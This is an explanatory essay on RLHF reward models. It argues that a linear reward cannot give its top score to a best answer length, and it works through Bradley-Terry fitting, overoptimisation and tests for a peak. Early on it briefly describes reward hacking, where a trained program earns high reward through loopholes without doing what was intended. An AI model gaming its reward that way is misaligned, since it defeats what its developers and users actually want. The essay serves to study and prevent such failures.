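# Reward models for preferences that peak: why a linear reward cannot represent a best answer length, and what can

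## How a reward is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers fit this function to people's choices between answers, then use it to train a language model. This practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high reward.

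The third step can only be as good as the function learned in the second, and the form of that function limits which preferences it can represent. For many properties of an answer, people want a certain amount and no more. Length is the clearest example, since an answer can be too short to help or so long that nobody finishes it. The simplest kind of reward model, a weighted sum of measured properties, cannot give its highest score to a length in the middle.

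### Why developers learn a reward instead of writing one

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and a designer has to specify what earns it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that in many applications nobody can define success formally, and that a program trained on a poor definition tends to find loopholes that earn a high reward without doing what the designer intended. Researchers call this reward hacking.

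The standard illustration of learning a reward from comparisons became a simulated robot doing a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) repeatedly showed a person two short video clips of the robot and asked which was better. After 900 such comparisons, made in under an hour, the robot could do a backflip and land upright. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and the robot they trained on it did flip, but "a lot less elegant[ly]". Most people can recognize a good backflip but could not write a formula for it, and something similar holds for a good answer to a question.

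### What a comparison records

A pairwise comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt someone preferred. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, because they found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

Later measurements mostly agree, though the size of the advantage depends on what one measures. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had annotators judge aesthetic quality both ways. Rank correlations between individual annotators and the group's consensus were modestly higher with comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than with scores (0.71 to 0.87). The annotators differed far more in how they used the scale. One annotator's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (a 1 or a 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, so a 4 from one person is hardly comparable to a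 4 from another. Comparisons avoid that problem but have a smaller one with ties, which some annotators never called and one called for about a quarter of the pairs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons faster and more consistent than ratings for image captions, though it had only eight participants.

But a comparison provides very little information. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the other one, not correct in any absolute sense. If someone prefers a 500-token answer to a 600-token one, both may still be far too long. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.) On some interfaces, annotators also rate how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.

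### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from wins and losses to scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. In its original form each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) gives the equivalent form in logarithms, which is the one that reward modelling uses. Let the reward r be the logarithm of the strength. Then

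P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If two answers have equal rewards, people prefer each one half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, people prefer the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

To fit a reward function, the developer starts with a family of candidates and picks the one under which the formula makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice, as Lambert sets out, this means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so minimising the loss favours functions that score the chosen answers higher.

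The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. This does not affect the best length, because raising a whole curve by 10 leaves its highest point at the same length. Comparisons do determine how spread out the rewards are. Doubling every difference turns a 73% preference into an 88% one, so people who agree with each other more produce a steeper reward.

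There are good reasons to doubt that people behave like this. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) notes that the model was developed for matches between players, and that it was unclear why it should work when few of the answers are ever compared with each other. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, concludes that essentially none of the axioms under which a single number can represent someone's preferences hold in RLHF. For instance, preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the interface frames the choice. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model to assume that the human answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

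These doubts are fair, but the problem with peaks comes from the choice of r, so it would remain even if Bradley-Terry described people perfectly.

### Two ways to use a reward

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also selects answers by score, then trains the language model further on the selected answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this method through WebGPT, Llama 2 and other systems.

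The other use is to train the language model directly to earn reward. Since the reward is only a stand-in for quality, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the reference model (the language model as it was before this training). The quantity to maximise is then

reward − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and is zero when the two are identical. Lambert calls this the most popular safeguard as of 2026, and derives what the ideal result looks like: each answer gets its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by 2.7. With β = 0.5 it multiplies them by 7.4. A small β therefore optimises the reward hard, and if the reward is wrong somewhere, training too hard against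 it makes the true quality fall. That fall is overoptimisation.

### Features and linear rewards

A feature is a measurable property of an answer, such as its length in tokens or the number of steps it lists. A linear reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Fitting a linear reward means finding its weights. The form is much older than language models. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, presents it as a standard tool for predicting choices in marketing and transport, where researchers call the reward "utility". Someone choosing a car might put a negative weight on price and a positive one on boot space. Each extra litre of boot space then adds the same amount to the car's score, however big the boot already is.

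"Linear" always means linear *in some list of features*, and the backflip reward that the researchers wrote by hand shows why the qualification matters. It reads

backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide),

where backroll, height and backslide come from the robot's sensors and "effort" stands here for a term that combines its motor commands with sensor readings. In those four quantities the reward is not linear, since it multiplies them together. Multiply out the bracket, though, and it becomes

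1 × (backroll) + 0.3 × (backroll × height) + 0.1 × (backroll × effort) + 0.05 × (backroll × backslide),

which is a perfectly ordinary linear reward in four new features with weights 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Nothing about the function has changed except the list. Even a large neural reward model usually ends in a weighted sum, as Lambert describes, but over features that the network has learned for itself. So the statement that a linear reward cannot represent some preference is incomplete until one says which features it has to work with.

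### Monotone preferences and peaks

A preference is monotone in a feature if it only rises or only falls as the feature grows, with everything else held fixed. Nearly everyone's preference among phones is monotone in battery life (more is better) and in price (less is better).

A non-monotone preference changes direction at least once. For example, adding salt to soup improves it up to a point and then makes it worse. The peak is the amount at which quality is highest, with lower quality on both sides. Some non-monotone preferences have a dip in the middle instead. Many people like tea hot or iced but dislike it lukewarm. A preference can also look monotone because people have tried too little of the range. A cook who has always undersalted the soup will correctly report that every extra pinch helped.

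Christiano and colleagues trained a program on a preference with a peak, though they did not remark on the peak. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, a player normally scores by overtaking other cars, so getting further ahead is always better. The researchers instead used about 1,300 comparisons to reward the program for driving level with the other cars. Falling behind and pulling ahead were now both bad, and the best gap was zero. The program learned to stay almost exactly even with moving cars for much of the time. Its reward model was a neural network that took screen images as input and had no fixed weight on the size of the gap.

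Choice modellers have a model made for such cases, the ideal-point model, in which each person has a preferred point and chooses the item closest to it. Truong covers it in *Human Preference Models*, from the same Stanford course.

### The router question

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router. A 50-token answer leaves out which button to hold and for how long, while a 600-token answer buries the button under a history of home networking. Let l be the length of the answer in hundreds of tokens, and let its true quality be

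u(l) = −(l − 2)².

The best answer has 200 tokens and a quality of 0. Everything else is negative, and quality falls faster the further the length gets from 200. The formula is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic easy; nobody has measured that router answers peak at 200 tokens. If people choose according to Bradley-Terry with u as the reward, their choices come out like this:

| Length in tokens | Quality u | How often people prefer the 200-token answer to it |
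|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.25 | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 73% |
| 300 | −1 | 73% |
| 400 | −4 | 98% |

Users split evenly between a 100-token answer and a 300-token answer, since both miss the preferred length by the same amount. A 300-token answer beats a 50-token answer 78% of the time, but a 100-token answer beats a 400-token answer 95% of the time. Whether these users prefer the longer reply therefore depends on which two lengths are compared.

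Best-of-N with the true quality as its reward keeps the best answer it samples. Given four answers of 80, 190, 320 and 600 tokens, with qualities of −1.44, −0.01, −1.44 and −16, it keeps the 190-token answer.

### Irrelevant length and best length

People who complain that reward models score long answers too highly may be making either of two claims. The claims are easy to confuse because both imply that a score that keeps rising with length is wrong.

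The first claim is that length is irrelevant to quality, so two answers that are equally correct and clear should get the same score, however long they are. On this view, a reward model that scores the longer one higher has a length bias. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that get into preference data and from there into the finished model, but says it is easier to detect and reduce than some of the others.

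The second claim is that an answer has a best length. The user with the broken router has to read the whole answer before the connection comes back, so extra words delay the repair even if they are all true. The reward should therefore rise with length up to a peak and then fall. Lambert's point about verbosity does not support this claim, because a bias towards long answers can exist whether or not there is a best length.

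The two claims require opposite fixes. Fitting a peak to the data builds the annotators' habits into the reward if length is irrelevant, but if length has a best value, removing its influence discards something users care about. In the router example, which was built so that length has a best value, a reward with no length effect would give a 600-token answer the same score as a 200-token one, although the true gap between them is 16 points.

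## What a linear reward does to a preference with a peak

Take two answers to the router question with lengths a and b, in hundreds of tokens, and let a be the longer. The difference in their true quality is

u(a) − u(b) = (b − 2)² − (a − 2)² = (a − b)(4 − a − b).

The factor a − b is positive, so the sign depends on whether a + b is less than 4. The longer answer is therefore better exactly when the pair midpoint (the average length of the two answers) is below 200 tokens. For example, a 300-token answer beats a 50-token one (midpoint 175), but a 400-token answer loses to a 100-token one (midpoint 250).

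If m is the midpoint in hundreds of tokens, the difference becomes (a − b)(4 − 2m). An extra 100 tokens changes quality by 4 − 2m points, which is 3 for a pair centred on 50 tokens, 0 for one centred on 200, and −2 for one centred on 300.

Now suppose a developer uses a linear reward, r = wl, for answers that differ only in length. The difference between two rewards is

r(a) − r(b) = w(a − b).

The linear reward has a constant w where the true difference has 4 − 2m, which changes sign at the peak. If w is positive, the longer answer scores higher in every pair; if w is negative, the shorter one does; and if w is zero, every pair is a tie, so no value of w puts 200 tokens first. Replacing length with its logarithm would not help, because any function that only rises with length ranks the answers in the same order.

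Given the four answers of 80, 190, 320 and 600 tokens, best-of-N picks the 600-token answer if w is positive and the 80-token answer if w is negative. The 190-token answer, which is nearly perfect, can win only by a random tie-break when w is zero.

### Fitting the weight to three sets of answers

A developer would normally fit w to data, but the data often do not reveal the problem.

Suppose the developer has router answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens and shows people all three pairs equally often. To keep sampling noise out of the picture, suppose also that so many people choose that the recorded shares equal the true probabilities. For each pair, let d be the difference in length and p the share of people who choose the longer answer. Fitting w as before, by maximum likelihood, means setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero, which gives

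Σ d × p = Σ d × σ(wd),

with both sums running over the pairs. In words, the fitted model has to predict the same average length gap between chosen and rejected answers as the data contain.

The true shares follow from the midpoint formula. People choose 100 tokens over 50 with probability σ(1.25) = 0.777, 150 over 100 with probability σ(0.75) = 0.679, and 150 over 50 with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The equation becomes

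0.5 × 0.777 + 0.5 × 0.679 + 1 × 0.881 = 0.5 × σ(w/2) + 0.5 × σ(w/2) + 1 × σ(w),

or 1.609 = σ(w/2) + σ(w). At w = 2 the right-hand side is 0.731 + 0.881 = 1.612, very slightly too large, and the solution is w = 1.99. This is no accident. The three pairs have midpoints of 75, 125 and 100 tokens, where an extra 100 tokens is worth 2.5, 1.5 and 2 points, and the fit settles on a kind of average.

The case with answers of 250, 300 and 350 tokens is the mirror image. The left-hand side of the equation is 0.391, and the solution is w = −1.99.

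For answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens the equation is

1 × 0.731 + 1 × 0.269 + 2 × 0.5 = 2σ(w) + 2σ(2w).

The left-hand side is 2, so w = 0.

| Lengths in the data (tokens) | Pair midpoints | Fitted w per 100 tokens | Length the reward ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100, 150 | 75, 100, 125 | +2.0 | the longest available |
| 250, 300, 350 | 275, 300, 325 | −2.0 | the shortest available |
| 100, 200, 300 | 150, 200, 250 | 0 | none |

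The users are the same in all three rows, and they choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

The zero weight is probably the most misleading of these results. People choose the 200-token answer over each of its rivals 73% of the time, but the fitted reward predicts an even split. The weight is zero because the comparisons below the peak cancel the ones above it, but a developer who saw it would naturally conclude that length is irrelevant.

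The +2.0 is also misleading because the fit looks so good. It predicts 73%, 73% and 88% for the three pairs, when the true figures are 78%, 68% and 88%, and it picks the more popular answer every time. The model would pass a test on held-out comparisons of these lengths. But the same weight puts a 600-token answer 8 points above a 200-token one, a predicted preference of 99.96% for the longer answer, when almost every user would choose the shorter one.

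The weight also depends on how often each pair appears. If the developer uses the lengths 100, 200 and 300 but shows people the 100–200 pair three times as often as either of the other pairs, the weight moves from 0 to +0.23, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

### What a misspecified fit converges to

A model is misspecified when no member of its family matches the process that produced the data. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) shows that the maximum likelihood estimate still "converges to a well defined limit" as the data grow, though that limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a later book by White on the same subject, describes the limit as the best approximation to the truth.

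"Best" here means closest in KL divergence, the same measure that the KL penalty uses. For pairwise comparisons, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make this precise in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* by splitting the Bradley-Terry loss into two parts. One part is a constant that does not depend on the reward. The other is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the compared pairs in proportion to how often each occurs. Pairs that nobody compared have no effect on the loss. If the family of rewards contains the true one, the fit recovers the true choice probabilities on the compared pairs. Otherwise, it converges to the member of the family with the smallest average divergence on those pairs.

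In the router example, this average divergence is 0.004 for the lengths 50, 100 and 150, and 0.074 for the lengths 100, 200 and 300. So the fit that would do the most harm at 600 tokens also matches its own data most closely. Collecting more comparisons of the same short answers would only bring the estimated weight closer to +1.99. Adding longer answers would lower the weight towards zero and eventually make it negative, but the reward would never have a peak.

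The sign of w therefore depends on which lengths the developer happened to compare, and one cannot infer the users' preference from it. The same effect is well known in ordinary regression. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) fits a straight line to y = x² plus noise. The best slope is +1 if x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, −1 if it is spread evenly from −1 to 0, and 0 if it is spread evenly from −1 to 1. This curve has a dip instead of a peak, but the three slopes follow the same pattern as the three weights.

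People trained in regression can easily miss this, because the standard theory takes the values of the predictor as given and models only the response. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) warns that ignoring the predictor's distribution is "perilous under misspecification". For least-squares regression, *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves that the slope depends on this distribution if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. If the weight on length changes when a developer refits it to longer answers, the developer has good reason to suspect that the true relation is curved, and can test this by plotting people's choices against the midpoint of the two lengths in each pair.

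Two teams with identical users could easily publish opposite findings without either making a fitting mistake. If one compares short answers and the other compares long ones, the first will report that users like detail and the second that they like brevity. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) suggests this as one source of the conflicting estimates researchers find when they pool many studies. It adds that the cause is easy to diagnose with one predictor but can become almost impossible to diagnose with several, if the studies report only separate summary statistics for each predictor. Reward models usually have many features, so publishing a dataset's average answer length may not be enough to explain a surprising weight.

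The uncertainty that fitting software prints next to the weight also does not show whether a straight line was a sensible choice. White showed that the standard significance tests are invalid under misspecification and proposed more robust ones, but even a robust test of whether w differs from zero concerns only the best straight line for that sample.

### Optimising against the fitted weight

A wrong weight does harm only once someone optimises against it. Suppose the lengths of the language model's answers to the router question are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 150 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and the answers have an average quality of −0.5. The developer has fitted w = +2 to short answers and now trains the language model with a KL penalty of strength β.

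When r = wl, Lambert's factor e^(r/β), which rescales the probability of each answer, turns a normal distribution into another with the same standard deviation. The mean moves up by the variance times w/β. In hundreds of tokens,

new mean = 1.5 + 0.25 × 2/β = 1.5 + 0.5/β.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average true quality is −(μ − 2)² − s². A language model can therefore lose quality because its mean differs from 2 or because its outputs vary around that mean.

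If the developer instead used the true quality u as the reward, the result would again be normal, but its variance would shrink to 1/(4 + 2/β) and its mean would be (6 + 4/β)/(4 + 2/β), which approaches 2 as β falls.

| β | Mean length, linear reward | Quality | KL | Mean length, true reward | Quality | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 150 | −0.5 | 0 | 150 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 167 | −0.28 | 0.09 |
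| 0.25 | 350 | −2.5 | 8 | 183 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 650 | −20.5 | 50 | 192 | −0.05 | 0.83 |

With weak optimisation, the linear reward does as well as the true one. At β = 1 it does slightly better (−0.25 against −0.28), because its constant push moves the mean length to 200, while the true reward pushes less as answers approach the peak. But the linear reward also moves the model more than five times as far from the reference model as the true reward does. With roughly the same drift, the true reward at β = 0.25 reaches −0.11.

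A developer who stopped at β = 1 would have good reason to be happy with the linear reward. Quality has risen from −0.5 to −0.25, the answers are more complete, and users who compare old answers with new ones will generally approve. These results would encourage the developer to lower β further, which removes the gain. At β = 0.5 the mean length is 250 tokens and quality is back at −0.5. At still lower values of β, the language model is worse than it was before training.

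A developer could not detect the problem from the reward alone. The average linear reward is 3 before training and rises to 4, 7 and 13 as β falls, while the true quality drops from −0.25 to −20.5. This is a simple case of overoptimisation. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general hazard as rewarding behaviour that usually accompanies the goal but has no value in itself. Here that behaviour is extra length, which does accompany quality among answers of 50 to 150 tokens.

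The linear reward shifts the distribution of answer lengths without narrowing it. The standard deviation stays at 50 tokens, so no value of β can raise the average quality above −0.25. The true reward shifts probability toward the best length from both sides, which reduces the standard deviation to 20 tokens at β = 0.1.

These figures assume that answer lengths are normally distributed, which is unreliable at 650 tokens, ten standard deviations above the original mean. Real lengths may well have a heavier upper tail, and the same reward would then push the mean even higher, until answers reached the maximum length the developer had set. The distribution affects the size of this effect but not its direction.

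Best-of-N has a milder effect, because it can only choose among answers the language model already writes. With w = +2, it keeps the longest. The longest of 4 answers averages about 201 tokens, with an average quality of −0.12. The longest of 100 averages 275 tokens, with an average quality of −0.61, which is again worse than a single answer picked at random.

### The verbosity weight in HelpSteer2

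Rewards of this kind have been used in practice. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA released a dataset in which annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained reward models to predict the five ratings. They reasoned, in part, that a model trained only on which answer was preferred can confuse length with quality, whereas one that predicts verbosity separately can distinguish them.

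To evaluate the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which the better answer should get the higher score, they had to turn five ratings into one number. For the smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, they used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity.

For the larger model, with 340 billion, the weight on verbosity was −0.33. (The helpfulness weight in that list appears as "0, 3", presumably a misprint for 0.3.)

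On the annotators' scale, a verbosity of 0 means the answer is as concise as possible, 2 means it is of average length, adequate for a full response, and 4 means it is particularly long or wordy. With a fixed weight of −0.4, going from 4 to 2 raises the reward by 0.8, and so does going from 2 to 0. If the other four ratings are equal, the tersest answer therefore always gets the highest reward. One extra point of correctness also adds 0.8, and the step from 4 to 3 on that scale can mean that a small amount of information is missing. So a terse answer with a small omission can tie with a complete answer of average length, as long as its helpfulness rating does not drop.

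Usually the helpfulness rating would suffer, and this is the best defence of the formula. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, so an answer that loses a point on one tends to lose about a point on the other. Suppose annotators rated three router answers as follows (the ratings are invented):

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Score |
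|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, omits the button | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 200 tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7.35 |
| 600 tokens, buries the button | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5.90 |

The middle-length answer scores highest. The formula is linear in the five ratings, but helpfulness and correctness do not rise linearly with length, so the total can peak at some number of tokens. The verbosity term always favours shorter answers, so whether there is a peak, and where, depends entirely on how well the helpfulness and correctness ratings reflect that an answer is too short.

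Sometimes a short answer is better. For one yes-or-no question, the annotation guidelines rate the one-word answer "No" above a full sentence that gives the same information. The formula also gives "No" the higher score, 7.6 points to 6.7.

Complexity has the same problem, except that its weight is positive. A rating of 0 means a child could follow the language and a 4 means it uses an expert's vocabulary, so the weight of +0.55 gives an answer rated 4 a 2.2-point advantage over one rated 0, all else being equal. But someone whose router has stopped working would probably prefer the answer a child could follow.

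Wang and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the ones that worked best on RewardBench, so the −0.4 reflects the pairs in that benchmark and does not measure how much people dislike long answers. Their own annotations show almost no linear relation between verbosity and helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.06.

In the older HelpSteer dataset, answers averaged 497 characters, against 1,493 in HelpSteer2, and the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was higher, at 0.26. A peak would produce the drop from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, since extra length adds less value as answers approach the best length. But Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as annotators being less swayed by wordiness. The prompts had also changed, from business tasks with long documents to ordinary chat, and so had the language models that wrote the answers, so the two correlations are only weak evidence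 for a peak.

The team left verbosity out of the score they used to train language models with reinforcement learning. That score included only helpfulness, correctness and coherence, with the same weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45. They also used SteerLM, a method that trains a language model to write answers with requested ratings. They requested the maximum of 4 on those three attributes but only 2 on complexity and verbosity. Their earlier work had requested 4 on every attribute, and they found that 2 on complexity and verbosity gave better answers. They report a comparison only with 4, so it does not show that 2 is better than 0. Still, no fixed weight on verbosity could have set a target in the middle of the scale.

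### When a linear reward is good enough

One good reason linear rewards remain popular is that they need little data. With 100 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs of router answers from before (50, 100 and 150 tokens), the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.4, so a weight of +2 is clearly distinguishable from zero. If the developer also fits a curvature by adding squared length as a feature, and its true value is −1, its standard error is about 1.1, so the data could not distinguish a peak from a straight line or even a dip. Putting the curvature two standard errors from zero would take around 500 comparisons of these lengths. With a small dataset, a developer who fits the more flexible reward may get a peak in a random place, which is not obviously better than having no peak.

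A linear reward is also easy to fit. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) notes that when the reward is linear in a fixed list of features, the loss is convex in the weights. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so standard algorithms can find the lowest point without getting stuck in a worse one. This is an advantage over training a neural network, but it isn't a reason to use raw length as the feature, because the loss is convex for any fixed features, such as the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed.

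Readable weights are useful as well. Anyone can see from HelpSteer2's weight of −0.4 that the reward favours terse answers, and can object. With a neural reward model, people would have to run tests to find the same preference.

But the right functional form is not enough. Das and colleagues construct an example in which the true reward is linear and the fitted reward still ranks the wrong answer first on one prompt. The example has two features. On nearly every prompt, the better answer is ahead by 1 on the first feature and tied on the second. On one rare prompt, it is behind by 0.5 on the first and ahead by 0.87 on the second. The true weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.87, so the better answer scores higher on every prompt. Random sampling will probably miss the rare prompt, and the learner will then put all its weight on the first feature and rank the two answers to the rare prompt in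 the wrong order. Collecting comparisons on that prompt fixes the problem. But in the router example, collecting comparisons on both sides of the peak would change the weight from +2 to 0, and the reward could not rank lengths at all.

The strongest argument for a linear reward is that it may be accurate wherever it will be used. If every answer the language model can produce is shorter than 200 tokens, then every pair has a midpoint below 200, and a positive weight ranks every pair correctly. *Models as Approximations I* points out that, in general, a linear model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range of data. A linear reward may be enough for a product that sends short text messages.

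Training changes the range of answer lengths. In the router example, about 84% of the reference model's answers are below the peak. After training with the linear reward, only half are below it at β = 1, and almost none at β = 0.25. The developer should therefore check the trained model's answer lengths, since it may no longer write answers of the lengths found in the comparison data.

A hard cap on length can keep the reward within its range. With a cap of 250 tokens, even unlimited optimisation of w = +2 drives every answer to 250, for a quality of −0.25. With a cap of 400, the quality is −4. But to choose a good cap, the developer needs to know roughly where the peak is, and the fitted weight contains no information about that.

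## Testing whether a preference has a peak

A developer can often locate the peak before fitting any reward by sorting the compared pairs by the midpoint of the two answer lengths. The weight of a linear reward fitted to the same comparisons cannot be used to locate it.

### Plotting choices against the midpoint

Start with pairs whose lengths differ by about the same amount, say 100 tokens. Group them by midpoint and work out how often people chose the longer answer in each group. The router users, for whom an extra 100 tokens is worth 4 − 2m points, choose like this:

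| Pair midpoint | Lengths compared | Longer answer wins | Best linear reward predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 and 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 150 | 100 and 200 | 73% | 50% |
| 200 | 150 and 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 250 | 200 and 300 | 27% | 50% |
| 300 | 250 and 350 | 12% | 50% |

A linear reward must predict the same share in every row, and with equal numbers of comparisons in each, the best-fitting prediction is 50%.

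A share that falls through 50% indicates a peak near the midpoint where it crosses, and one that rises through 50% indicates a dip. If the share stays above 50%, longer answers are better throughout the range, even if the advantage is shrinking. If it stays at 50% everywhere, length probably doesn't matter to these users. The plot therefore distinguishes users who don't care about length from users who want 200 tokens, even though both groups would produce a linear weight of zero.

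How often the longer answer wins depends on the gap in length as well as the midpoint. At a midpoint of 150 tokens, the longer answer wins 73% of the time if the gap is 100 tokens but 88% if it is 200. Pairs with different gaps can go on one plot if each share p is converted to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and divided by the gap in hundreds of tokens. For the router users this gives exactly 4 − 2m, whatever the gap. For other smooth quality curves it gives approximately the slope at the midpoint, less accurately as the gap widens. For example, if people cared about ratios, 100 and 400 tokens would be equally bad because each is a factor of two from 200. Pairs 100 tokens apart would then cross 50% at a midpoint of 206, which is close enough to the peak at 200, but pairs 300 tokens apart would cross at 250.

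Comparisons with narrow length gaps give more accurate but noisier results, because people's choices between answers of similar length are closer to random. Even with 100 comparisons in a group, a true share of 73% can easily be measured as anything from 64% to 82%.

### Adding a squared term

The plot is a way of looking at the data, and a developer will usually want a formal comparison as well. The simplest is to fit a second reward with squared length as an extra feature:

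r = w₁l + w₂l².

The difference between two rewards is then (a − b)(w₁ + 2w₂m), so the log-odds per 100 tokens can rise or fall at a constant rate as the midpoint m grows. Under the linear reward, they stay the same. For the router users, the fit would recover w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −1, which puts the peak at −w₁/(2w₂) = 2, or 200 tokens.

On the five groups of pairs in the table, the average loss per comparison is 0.693 for the linear reward and 0.518 for the quadratic one. The standard likelihood-ratio test doubles the total reduction in loss across all comparisons and checks whether the result exceeds 3.84, which would happen by chance only 5% of the time if the true reward were linear. With 100 comparisons, the result is about 35, which is very strong evidence against the linear reward.

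With 100 comparisons of only the short answers (50, 100 and 150 tokens), the doubled improvement is just 0.8. Failing to find curvature in such data is therefore very weak evidence against a peak at 200 tokens.

### Checking that the slope changes sign

A significant squared term shows that the effect of length changes, but the effect may shrink without ever reversing. Imagine users for whom quality rises by 2 points per 100 tokens up to 200 tokens and then stays flat, because they skim anything after that. They never prefer a shorter answer. The table shows how often they choose the longer one, and what the best-fitting quadratic reward predicts:

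| Pair midpoint | Longer answer wins | Quadratic reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 90% |
| 150 | 88% | 83% |
| 200 | 73% | 73% |
| 250 | 50% | 59% |
| 300 | 50% | 44% |

The preference here rises steeply with length and then stays flat, so it has no peak. A quadratic reward fitted to 100 comparisons still has one, at 281 tokens, well inside the data. The squared term is also clearly significant, because the doubled improvement over a linear reward is about 13. The fitted curve turns down because a quadratic cannot rise steeply and then stay flat.

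The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn makes this objection to quadratic tests in *Two Lines* (2018). He shows that their false-positive rate can be 100%, for instance when the true relationship is y = log(x), which flattens but never turns around. He instead fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The result counts as a peak only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second significantly negative. Neither line needs to match the shape of the curve, since each only estimates the average slope in its region.

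Simonsohn designed the test for ordinary regression, but it can easily be adapted to comparisons by fitting one linear reward to the pairs with low midpoints and another to the pairs with high midpoints. For the router users, splitting at 200 tokens and leaving out the pairs centred exactly on that length gives weights of about +1.4 and −1.4. With 50 comparisons on each side, each weight is about four standard errors from zero. For the users who skim, the second weight is zero, so the test correctly finds no peak.

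The hard part is choosing where to split. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017), the blog post that introduced the test, reports simulations in which splitting at the highest point of the fitted quadratic was the least powerful option. Simonsohn recommends a procedure he calls "Robin Hood", which moves the split to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. He also warns against forcing the two lines to meet. He added a correction after a reader found a case with a false-positive rate of about 20%. One segment in that case was noisier than the other, and using standard errors that allow for unequal noise fixed the problem.

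A squared term can be significant even when there is no peak. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed a psychology paper that claimed workers are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. In that study, 188 workers rated their own AI use from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. The squared term was significant, but the two-lines test gave p = 0.81. About 38% of the ratings lay between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7, where it supposedly fell. When Simonsohn dropped the ratings below 2, the peak disappeared, even though he kept all the data from the supposed decline. A preference dataset with many short answers and few long ones could show a false peak in the same way.

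### Length comes with content and difficulty

If the slope really does change sign, the developer knows that people prefer medium-length answers to shorter and longer ones, but doesn't yet know whether length is the reason.

Longer answers usually contain more information. The 50-token router answer is bad because it leaves out which button to hold, not because it is short. If an editor rewrote one complete answer at several lengths and kept the facts the same, people might well prefer the shortest version every time. The peak in the original data would then combine the effect of content, which improves quality up to about 200 tokens, with the effect of wordiness, which always lowers it.

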